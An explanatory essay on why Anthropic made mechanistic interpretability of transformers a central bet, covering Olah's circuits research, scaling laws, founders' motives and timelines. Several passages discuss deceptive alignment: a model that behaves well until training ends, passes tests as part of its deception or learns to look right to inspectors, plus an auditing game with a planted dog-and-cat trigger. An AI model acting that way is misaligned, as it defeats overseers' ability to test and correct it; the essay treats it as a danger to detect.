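# Anthropic's early bet on mechanistic interpretability of transformers

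## What is mechanistic interpretability, and how did it come to Anthropic?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Neural networks are the programs behind today's AI systems. Nobody writes their rules by hand. Training produces the rules as a very large collection of numbers that does its job well but is close to unreadable. The research began outside Anthropic, on networks that classify photographs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took up the work when former OpenAI employees founded it in early 2021, and applied it to the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models.

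### Networks, tokens and layers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. Training sets the weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the numbers that the neurons pass on, called activations, change with every input. Researchers say that a neuron with a high activation "fires".

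Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the main researcher in this story, often compares neural networks to ordinary software. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he likens the parameters to a compiled program, which is machine instructions without the source code, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. An instruction means little unless you know what is in the memory it operates on, so decoding the parameters requires understanding the activations too.

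A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a sentence, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In a transformer, each position in the text has its own vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a plain stack of neurons) process each position separately. A model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" without information from anywhere else in the text, but to predict a surname that appeared only once, forty words earlier, it needs attention heads to retrieve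 it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic's first paper on reverse engineering transformers, that OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of its day, has 96 of these alternating layers.

### Olah's group and the image models

In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the host says Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, building tools to visualise the insides of networks, and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. Several of Olah's early approaches failed. Describing networks by the way they bend their data geometrically worked only for trivial systems, and compressing their activations into fewer dimensions didn't work well either. The approach that lasted, which Olah calls "almost stupidly simple",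 was to find out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect.

Researchers can study what a neuron does by feeding the network many photographs and collecting those that make the neuron fire. This can mislead, because a neuron that fires at pictures of dogs might be responding to the grass in them. The group therefore relied on a second technique, feature visualisation, which starts from an image of noise and alters it step by step to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more strongly, so the technique separates cause from correlation. The images have lurid, psychedelic colours. Olah attributes this to the process finding an extreme stimulus, and to many of these neurons responding to any sharp difference in colour across an edge.

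In March 2020 the group set out a research programme in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper made three claims about neural networks, based mostly on one image classifier, InceptionV1. The group called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about living cells that Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have lasted, and the other was badly wrong.

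According to the claim about features, networks represent understandable properties of their input, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a floppy ear. A feature may be represented by a single neuron or by a particular combination of neurons in a layer, which the group calls a direction. The essay's best-supported example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Feature visualisation of these neurons produces curves, and the photographs that make them fire contain curves. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set the weights of a blank network by hand, based on their account of how curve detection works, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce working neurons. It doesn't rule out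 that the neurons sometimes fire for something else, as the researchers acknowledge.

The next claim was that people can read a circuit's computation off its weights. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. One example is the car detector, a neuron in the middle-to-late part of InceptionV1. The layer before it contains neurons for wheels and neurons for windows. In this type of network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, so the weights record where a thing has to be as well as what it is. The car detector's grids favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the neuron identifies a car by the presence of windows above wheels.

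A similar reading of a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 revealed a more elaborate design. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and they merge into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Nobody specified this design, and a cruder one that responded to any mix of snout and fur would have been easier to build.

Universality, the remaining claim, holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks, whatever their design and training data. If it is true, researchers can catalogue parts once and recognise them in other networks, but they must start again with each new model if it is mostly false. Olah and colleagues had only limited evidence for universality, which they called "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four different image networks. Those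 are simple features from early layers, where one would most expect networks to be similar.

The essay also reported a difficulty. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The car feature, which is cleanly represented in one layer, is spread in the next across neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This mixing of features turned out to be a much larger problem in language models.

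A year later, still at OpenAI, the group studied CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, and found neurons more abstract than any in InceptionV1. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana", which suggested that an image model was doing something close to language processing.

### What mattered, and how it was used

Most interpretability research on images at the time tried instead to identify which parts of the input had influenced a model's decision. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that contributed most to the answer "dog". According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), such methods are valuable because their explanations are intuitive. The survey also describes LIME and SHAP, which can be applied to almost any model, as especially influential. But these methods show how sensitive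 the output is to parts of the input without explaining how the model produces that output.

Suppose a saliency map for the car detector highlights the wheels in a street scene. The network might be detecting windows above wheels, or it might respond to any two dark circles side by side, in which case it would also classify a pair of dark dinner plates as a car. The maps might look the same even though the algorithms differ, and the algorithm determines how the network classifies an unfamiliar picture.

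Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, at a time when other researchers were growing sceptical of those methods. Its use has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings. The strictest requires a claim about causes inside the network, and the loosest covers all AI interpretability research. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes work from as far back as the 1980s in the field's history, though the people who did that work did not call it mechanistic interpretability.

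Anthropic's working definition of mechanistic interpretability comes from its own 2021 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues compare the work to a programmer's attempt to turn a complicated binary, the machine-readable form of a program, back into source code that people can read.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

While Olah's team was examining single neurons, other people at OpenAI were studying how the overall performance of language models depends on size. They found surprisingly regular patterns, called scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as parameters, data and computation grow. The usual measure of that error is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

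Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that doubling a model's parameters reduces its loss, or average prediction error, by about 5 per cent, provided that data and training time don't run short. This small improvement drew attention because it recurred with each further doubling over a very wide range of sizes, while the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. A laboratory could therefore train small models and use the results to estimate how well a far larger one would predict text before paying to train it. But the law covers only average error and doesn't explain what happens inside the larger model. Olah pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear abruptly while the average error falls smoothly.

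Half of the paper's ten authors later went to Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of the company's founders, led the research. Tom Brown, another founder, worked on the transformer code, and Tom Henighan ran comparisons with an older type of network. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, provided guidance.

Many of the same people are credited in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Amodei "designed and led the research". Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to help decide the size of the model and the amount of training data. The credits also include two other future founders, Ben Mann and Jack Clark. Mann and Brown helped build the model and the systems for training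 it, and Clark led the analysis of its ethical impacts.

### The move to Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a new project, which would probably put research ahead of products. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* used Twitter and LinkedIn to identify the colleagues: Olah, Clark, Brown, McCandlish, Henighan and Mann, along with Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. The list was second-hand, but it proved correct. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, became Anthropic's president, and the other eight co-wrote the company's transformer paper a year later.

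On May 28, 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It listed GPT-3, scaling laws and circuit-based interpretability among its team's earlier achievements. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least eleven people had come over from OpenAI. Anthropic had 17 staff and no office when Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours that year. He described the company as "making a big bet on interpretability", which he thought was unusual for an AI company.

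Anthropic got much of OpenAI's scaling group and the leader of its interpretability team. The December 2021 transformer paper shares five of its 25 authors with the scaling-law paper, which had ten, but only one, Olah, with *Zoom In*, which had six. Most of the people who then worked on transformer circuits had not worked on the earlier image-model research, often called the Distill project after the online journal that published it.

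The move to Anthropic also shifted the research from image models to language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that the founders decided from the start to make interpretability central to the company and to focus it on language models. He wrote this years later, but the documents from 2021 fit his account. Olah said in the interview that the company was studying interpretability in large models, the kind it considered most important for safety. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that there had been a serious attempt to reverse engineer image models, but nothing comparable for language models.

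Saphra and Wiegreffe object to how this turn happened. Language processing researchers had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016, and by 2019 they had linked individual neurons to sentiment and attention heads to grammar, sometimes with causal experiments. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers arrived from computer vision, did not engage with that community, and rediscovered some of its results. The complaint is reasonable as history, but it applies less to the Anthropic paper's narrower statement, which was about decoding a whole model's weights. The paper also acknowledged that many of its individual points could be found in earlier work.

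By studying image models, the group had developed a method and examined some parts of those models closely, but the parts were all small. In 2021, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, Olah estimated that the largest circuit the group had carefully understood contained about 50,000.

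## Why did a company built on scaling take up interpretability?

GPT-3 was about three and a half million times larger than that circuit, so studying circuits was an odd speciality for a company that planned to work on the largest models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws are in some ways almost the opposite of circuits, because they reduce a network to a few variables and leave out the detail.

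The founders argued at the time that large models would develop abilities and faults nobody had predicted, that testing would miss some of these, and that looking inside the models might catch them. Documents from 2019 to 2022 record how this reasoning developed and are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they wrote later, including *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 statement of its strategy.

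### Olah's reasons before Anthropic

The earliest detailed record is second-hand. On November 1, 2019, while Olah was still at OpenAI, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah thanked him for the post in the comments.

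Hubinger described four ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Olah thought auditing was the most important. A laboratory would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and if it found something dangerous, it could discard the model and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, a golfer's word for a free second shot. His team was practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to work out what had changed by studying the network's insides, without looking at the pictures it got wrong.

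The ban on looking at errors makes the game a fair rehearsal, since a real auditor would be searching for faults that hadn't shown up yet. But the players know there is a fault to find, while a real auditor doesn't and has to decide when to stop looking. Retraining after a failed audit is also risky, because a laboratory that kept retraining until a model passed would tend to end up with a model whose faults its tools couldn't detect. Hubinger also added the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

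Olah also argued that understanding why a model worked would let researchers design the next one deliberately and better anticipate how it might fail. They mostly improved models by trial and error, keeping whatever scored best. Olah compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

An obvious objection is that this would also produce more capable models sooner. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that it probably would. But he thought understanding would speed up progress only if it was a better way to build models than automated trial and error, and in that case the whole field would have a reason to understand what it built. This argument is sensible, but it leaves out the possibility that interpretability researchers discover a few useful tricks and everyone else copies the tricks without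 the understanding.

By 2021 the question had hardly come up in practice. Olah told 80,000 Hours that there were no compelling examples of interpretability making models better, and that in some ways he liked it that way. The design argument also fitted poorly with scaling. The founders had found in their scaling-law paper that a network's exact shape matters little compared with its size, which leaves less to gain from careful design. Anthropic did not repeat the design argument in its funding announcements of 2021 and 2022.

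Hubinger described two more speculative uses. Trainers might reward a model for how it reached an answer, as teachers give marks for working. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that the model may learn to look right to the people inspecting it. The other use was "microscope AI", in which people would study a trained model to learn what it had picked up about the world, then act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the AI act. For Google Translate, the equivalent would be an interface to everything the program had learned about languages. Olah found the idea beautiful but expected such systems to lose out to AI agents, which take actions on their own.

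Olah also expected models to become easier to understand as they became stronger, at least for a while, which made interpretability more attractive to anyone who planned to train large models. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, in his view because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. Stronger models have crisper concepts. Olah thought this improvement would continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become alien to people.

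The evidence for this was thin. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. In 2021 he could also point to a paper by Jacob Hilton, in which networks trained on more varied data developed more readable features. Both findings came from particular networks of modest size. Olah also acknowledged in the interview that a larger model has more neurons but also more things worth representing, so nobody knew whether neurons that mix several features would become rarer with scale.

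### What testing might miss

By 2021 Olah was more concerned about problems that don't show up in a model's behaviour. Testers can only try cases that somebody has thought of. A model may also do the right thing for the wrong reason, for instance to earn reward (the score that some training methods give for good behaviour) rather than to help, and it might then behave differently when circumstances change. Olah gave 80,000 Hours the mild example of some of the largest language models of the day, which answered a question wrongly but got it right when it was reworded. He hesitated to call this lying. Smaller models didn't have the problem because they struggled to produce anything coherent.

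Olah made the argument more sharply that October, in the interpretability section he wrote for a call for research proposals. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead were running the call at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Olah distinguished safety problems that people can anticipate or easily observe from those they don't think to look for. Testing should catch the problems people anticipate, and human feedback can probably fix them, but there was much less of a plan for the rest. In the extreme case, a model understands how its training works, behaves well until training is over and then pursues other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", and AI researchers use the related term "deceptive alignment".

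A deceptive model would pass every behavioural test, because passing is part of the deception. Studying the algorithm it was running might expose that deception. Olah compared this to ordinary software engineering, in which people read the code as well as run it. This is the best of the arguments for interpretability, because it identifies a danger that more testing might never reveal. It also had the least evidence behind it, since nobody had yet used interpretability to catch a deceptive model.

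The evidence Olah did have came from CLIP, in which his group had found neurons for race, gender, religion, pregnancy, parental status, mental health and other traits. A neuron for Asian culture made CLIP more likely to choose the words "I feel pressured" for an image, and an LGBT neuron did the same for "I feel accepted". Work on bias in machine learning had mostly concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender, so inspecting the neurons raised concerns that people might otherwise have missed.

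Some of CLIP's neurons also responded to written words, which suggested that a label could make it misidentify an object. Indeed, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Olah thought such checkable predictions were a good way to keep researchers from fooling themselves. CLIP wasn't deceptive, though, and a deceptive model might be much harder to interpret.

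The comparison with software is also imperfect, because people can review code that others wrote to be readable, and neural networks are not written that way. Olah hoped to recover something like readable code from a neural network, though he told Hubinger that it might be as long as the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In the Open Philanthropy text, he estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons, and much less of any other network.

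He also explained how mixed neurons could defeat an audit. An auditor who found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites a neuron for cars, nurses and waterfalls, it's much less clear what the connection does. Something important might also be spread so thinly across many neurons that nobody notices it.

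Olah thought interpretability could be worth doing even if it only partly succeeded. If researchers couldn't understand a whole model, they might understand the part that handles social reasoning and check whether the model was being manipulative. In the Open Philanthropy text, he imagined that this part might make up only 0.1 per cent of a language model. If even that proved too hard, they might still catch some problems some of the time.

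Rob Wiblin, interviewing Olah for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that finding 80 per cent of the problems would not reassure people who expect AI to become superintelligent very quickly, because a single missed problem might be catastrophic. Olah replied that he still hoped to catch everything, but that even a few concrete examples of manipulative or treacherous systems, found in weaker models, would make it far easier to persuade people to act. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes interpretability more a source of warnings, which need only one convincing case, than a safeguard, which has to catch nearly everything.

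### Where scaling came in

The founders' interests in scaling and interpretability both concerned the question of what a larger model would be able to do. Scaling laws could not answer it because they predict only the average loss. Olah suggested in the interview that the smooth fall in loss might be the sum of many small jumps. If a model acquires ten thousand separate skills as it grows, each at a different size and each lowering the loss slightly, the loss falls smoothly across the whole range of sizes. Yet any one skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, appears suddenly. The people training the model would know how far the loss was going to fall but not which skill the model would acquire next.

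Olah said Anthropic suspected that each jump reflected an abrupt change in an underlying circuit, and wanted to study whether it did. This gave a scaling company a reason to care about interpretability, which would explain what the scaling curves did not.

Some jumps, however, may come from the test's scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right only about 8 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 77 per cent of the time. A test that gives credit only for complete answers can therefore make steady improvement look like a leap. A jump in the score needn't mean that a new circuit has formed, but the practical concern remains, because somebody relying on the model needs the complete answer.

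The main theme of Anthropic's early papers on language models was that the models could do things nobody expected. Elhage and colleagues began their December 2021 paper by noting that, even years after a large model is trained, its creators and users routinely discover things it can do, some of them harmful. They hoped reverse engineering would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and "perhaps even" anticipate those of future models. This was Amodei's reasoning as well as Olah's. According to the paper's list of contributions, Olah drafted the text and Amodei contributed heavily to its high-level framing.

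Olsson, Elhage and colleagues gave the same reasons in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), including the hope of anticipating problems in more powerful models. Anticipating problems is much harder than explaining an ability after it has appeared, because researchers would have to recognise the ability's beginnings before the model's behaviour showed any sign of it.

When Anthropic announced in April 2022 that it had raised another $580 million, Amodei said the company would explore the predictable side of scaling while examining "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge". More practically, Anthropic wanted to build models with better safeguards, and to have interpretability tools for looking inside them to confirm that the safeguards worked.

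Scaling research also influenced thinking about safety. Olah credited Kaplan with the idea that safety might have scaling laws of its own. How well a model follows people's wishes might vary predictably with its size and the amount of human feedback it gets. Researchers could then estimate the safety of models not yet built, instead of always catching up. Olah called part of this idea "extremely speculative".

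All this required large models, and the founders thought safety researchers should work alongside the people who trained those models. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, Anthropic aimed to "co-develop the latest safety techniques alongside scaling". Olah estimated that people who studied models made by others were one to three years behind. He thought a separate safety team might lag by six months to a year even at a company that trained large models, because it would need special software and colleagues who knew how to run the model. University groups with only a couple of graphics processors were much further behind.

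He illustrated the benefit with made-up numbers. One laboratory might devote 5 per cent of its effort to safety, and Anthropic 50 or 70 per cent. If safety research was also twenty times more effective on the largest models, that advantage would matter more than the difference in effort. Most of the argument depends on an effect of roughly that size, which nobody had measured.

The drawback was that Anthropic would be helping to build the models it worried about. Olah thought that large models were basically inevitable. If they proved too dangerous to build, he argued, only compelling evidence would cause a dramatic slowdown, and researchers would need large models to obtain it. He conceded that whenever people see someone use more computing power, the trend toward using more gets a little stronger. Every company can also argue that the others will build large models anyway, so inevitability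 is a weak reason for any one of them to join in.

It is less clear that interpretability needed such a company. The models analysed in the December 2021 paper had at most two layers, and many outside researchers could have trained them. Olah had told 80,000 Hours that people without huge computers could do interpretability. Elhage and colleagues say that experiments on large models informed their thinking, and Nelson Elhage had built a tool, Garcon, for examining the activations and parameters of models of any size. Large models were useful, above all for checking whether findings from small ones still held. But the access argument is stronger for safety research in general than for the work Anthropic published first.

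### Less lofty explanations

Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had worked on interpretability on and off for about seven years and admitted to being "probably slightly delusionally optimistic" about it. His presence may help explain why the company took up interpretability, and is the likeliest reason that it chose circuits over the many other kinds. It doesn't explain why so many of his colleagues joined in. Besides Olah, the core researchers on the December 2021 paper were Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, none of whom came from the *Zoom In* group. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, who came from the scaling side, also contributed "especially important insights", according to the paper. Anthropic had to build most of this team from scratch, which suggests that it decided to pursue interpretability and wasn't just continuing work begun at OpenAI out of habit.

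It also helped that few other people were doing the work. Olah described a field in which a careful researcher could study almost any neural network and find something nobody had seen before. For a small company, that was a good reason to expect early results. But plenty of machine learning researchers thought the field was unpromising, which could also explain why so few people worked in it. Olah recalled that a colleague he respected had once told him all interpretability research was bullshit.

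There is no direct evidence that Anthropic chose interpretability to help with hiring, although Olah thought the field could attract researchers. In 2019 Hubinger reported Olah's view that it could appeal to those who lacked large computers, wanted impressive results fairly soon or preferred a more traditional kind of science. Olah also hoped to bring in neuroscientists and systems biologists, but he was talking about how to enlarge the field. When he advertised Anthropic's vacancies in 2021, he listed two engineering jobs and one in security as the highest priorities, and mentioned a data visualisation job in interpretability afterwards.

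The commercial explanation has more support, though its clearest statement came late. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He gave the example of mortgage lenders, who may be legally required to explain their decisions. He was writing partly to goad competitors, whom he told to invest more in interpretability if they didn't like the prospect. The passage describes a plan for 2025 and doesn't explain why the founders chose the field.

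Olah did express a related hope in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that a company good at making safe and trustworthy models might profit. He said many organisations could now build useful models, but people couldn't rely on them and nobody understood how they worked. He thought this was becoming the main limit on their economic value. So the founders had money in mind from early on. But Olah expected the money to come from training safe models, and said Anthropic planned to share its safety research with everyone, which would give away much of any advantage. When the company announced its first funding, Amodei said it expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term.

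In May 2021 Anthropic presented interpretability as one of three research aims, along with making large models more reliable and building human feedback into their development. It didn't publish what share of its staff worked on interpretability, but an estimate gives some idea of how big the bet was. The company grew from 17 people in 2021 to around 40 in April 2022, so if the four core researchers on the December 2021 paper were the whole team, they made up between a tenth and a quarter of the company. The estimate is rough because other employees contributed and some of the four also did other work.

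More people worked on training models than on interpretability. Elhage and colleagues report that most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped develop its machine learning and training systems. The company was also spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, and two-layer models would have needed very little of the cluster's capacity.

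## Does expecting powerful AI soon favour slow research or count against it?

Reverse engineering a neural network is basic science, and nobody knows how long it will take. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the research may finish too late to be useful. A company that expected powerful AI that soon might reasonably have put all its effort into quicker methods, such as training models on human feedback. It might just as reasonably have started the slow work at once, because there would be no time for it later.

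### What Anthropic expected

*Core views on AI safety* is the fullest early statement of Anthropic's expectations. Anthropic published it on March 8, 2023, two years after the company's founding, so it is good evidence of what the company believed then but weaker evidence of what the founders believed in 2021.

The forecast started from the amount of computation used to train models. By Anthropic's estimates, GPT-3 took about 250 times as much as GPT-2, and the best models of early 2023 took about 50 times as much as GPT-3. The company expected a further increase of around 1,000 times over the next five years. That is roughly fourfold a year, slower than the tenfold annual growth that some of the founders had noticed in the mid-2010s. Even so, the largest models would be trained with about 50,000 times as much computation as GPT-3.

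Anthropic's staff had to guess what abilities more computation would bring. They knew how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and many of them felt that a considerably bigger jump could bring human-level performance at most tasks. The company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This estimate left out improvements in algorithms, which would bring the date closer.

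The 10 per cent was a minimum, and the case for preparing didn't need a higher figure. Anthropic thought its broader picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, though it admitted that working on AI might have biased it. It also noted that nearly everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong. Part of its confidence came from seeing that logical reasoning and handling images as well as text, which had seemed like possible obstacles in 2019, had not stalled progress by 2023.

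Anthropic later predicted that powerful AI would arrive much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes an official prediction of AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and reports that Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view. A ten-year research programme might be quick enough under the 2023 forecast, but it would be far too slow if such AI arrived by early 2027. By 2025, Amodei feared that powerful AI would arrive before interpretability was ready.

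### Three scenarios and an ambiguous test result

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough, including human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. The main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn others.

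Anthropic wanted research that would be useful however hard it was to make AI safe, which it called a "portfolio approach". If the problem turned out to be moderately easy, the company expected to make a lot of progress by improving techniques like Constitutional AI. If it was moderately hard, interpretability seemed the most promising approach. If it was close to impossible, interpretability might help prove that.

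The worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. Anthropic expected its other research to make them harder to tell apart, because if that research went well, it would produce models that seemed aligned (pursuing the aims people intended) even in very hard tests. One such test is the honeypot, which tempts a model with an apparent chance to misbehave and get away with it. A model that passes may be safe or deceptively aligned.

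Suppose testers think that one model in ten is deceptive. If honest and deceptive models both pass every test, the results give the testers no reason to change that estimate, however many tests they run. They need evidence that differs between the two kinds of model. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was "nearly impossible" with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called interpretability a "big, risky bet" and hoped to use it to find a model's unsafe parts or even provide strong guarantees of safety.

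Researchers might be able to settle the matter without looking inside the models. Olah himself suggested some ways to do this when he answered questions about *Core views* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Models may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, so researchers could look for clumsy attempts in smaller models or early in training. They could also supervise weak models poorly on purpose, see whether misbehaviour develops, and measure how it changes as the models and the supervision improve. But these methods work only if the problems of strong models show up first in weak ones.

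A commenter on Anthropic's forum post argued that inspecting a model after training couldn't provide strong guarantees, because a complex system can fail in new ways once people are using it. Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the model was in use. This is a good reason to doubt such guarantees, though an inspection could still catch some deceptive models before release.

In the same comment, Olah called interpretability a high-risk, high-reward bet that "may very well not succeed in time to matter". He said that if it did succeed, it would be a powerful way to find out whether the world was in a pessimistic scenario and to convince other people. Asked how likely each scenario was, Olah declined to give an official figure. He said that staff disagreed widely but on average gave the scenarios close to equal probability, because there was almost no evidence favouring any of them.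 He added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

### How the odds change with the forecast

To illustrate how short timelines affect slow research, suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable test for deception is equally likely to take 5, 9 or 15 years to develop, and that powerful AI will arrive after 6, 10 or 20 years.

If the research starts at once and AI arrives after 6 years, the test is ready only if the research takes 5 years, which has a one in three chance. If AI arrives after 10 years, the chance is two in three, and after 20 years the test is certain to be ready. Someone who expects AI soon might give the three arrival dates chances of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The overall chance that the test is ready in time is then 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.47.

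If the research starts four years later, it finishes after 9, 13 or 19 years. It is then never in time for AI that arrives after 6 years, and has only a one-in-three chance of being in time for AI that arrives after 10. The overall chance drops to 0.17. The table also gives the results with the percentages reversed, for someone who expects AI late.

| Chances of AI after 6, 10 and 20 years | Start now | Start four years later | Gain from starting now |
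|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20 and 10 per cent | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10, 20 and 70 per cent | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Expecting AI soon nearly halves the chance of success but triples the value of an early start. Starting early matters only if AI arrives in 6 or 10 years, and the short forecast makes that three times as likely. But if AI were certain to arrive within four years, starting early would gain nothing, because the research would fail whenever it began.

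The table compares interpretability now with interpretability later, but a company also has to choose between interpretability and other work. Suppose a quicker method is sure to be ready in three years and is half as valuable as the full test for deception. It is worth 0.5 under either forecast, which is slightly more than interpretability's 0.47 if AI is coming soon and much less than its 0.87 if AI is further off. So short timelines are a reason to start slow research immediately if a company is going to do it, but also a reason to prefer faster work.

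Real choices also depend on how much the work would help if it were ready. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, recommends considering the probability of each timeline and the impact a strategy would have in it. For example, someone who thinks a test for deception would be ignored in a six-year rush should give less weight to the six-year case, which accounted for much of the gain from starting early.

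The philosopher Toby Ord had discussed when to work on a future risk in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Starting early helps because some work has to be done in sequence, and hiring more people at the end can't make up for lost years. It is also easier to set a field's direction while it is young. But people see a distant problem less clearly and may work on the wrong thing, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Interpretability had already had this problem when Olah's group moved from image models to transformers. The group's general method was still useful, but its catalogue of curve and car detectors was not.

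### AI assistance and unfinished work

The example assumes that research always proceeds at the same speed and is worthless until it is finished. Both assumptions may be unfair to slow research.

AI might speed up interpretability research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Interpretability requires a lot of code, so this should help, but researchers still have to decide what to look for and whether an explanation is correct. AI also helps people build more powerful models, which could leave less time for the research.

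Faster research later on does not necessarily make an early start less important. Suppose, in the same example, that AI doubles the speed of interpretability research from the fourth year onwards and the deadline does not change. Under the short forecast, an early start then succeeds with probability 0.53 and a late one with probability 0.23. Both probabilities are higher than before, but the difference is still 0.30. This assumes that the early years of work remain useful, which they might not.

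*You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that starting a long project early often brings no advantage. A space probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 will probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040, because engines will have improved. Similarly, a multi-year training run begun in 2022 would have produced no better a model than a much shorter run begun in 2024. The argument is convincing for large pieces of software that AI will soon write easily. It is less convincing for the early stages of a science, when people are still finding out which questions to ask.

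Nesov (2025) proposes in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research programmes could still be useful because people could hand them to AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. In a reply, Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from work on existing systems.

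But Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël were both arguing mainly about more theoretical work. Nesov thought interpretability of language models was more likely to have short-term uses, and Charbel-Raphaël counted interpretability as part of the practical work that theory would displace. So by 2025, some people in AI safety no longer thought of interpretability as especially slow, though reverse engineering a whole model was.

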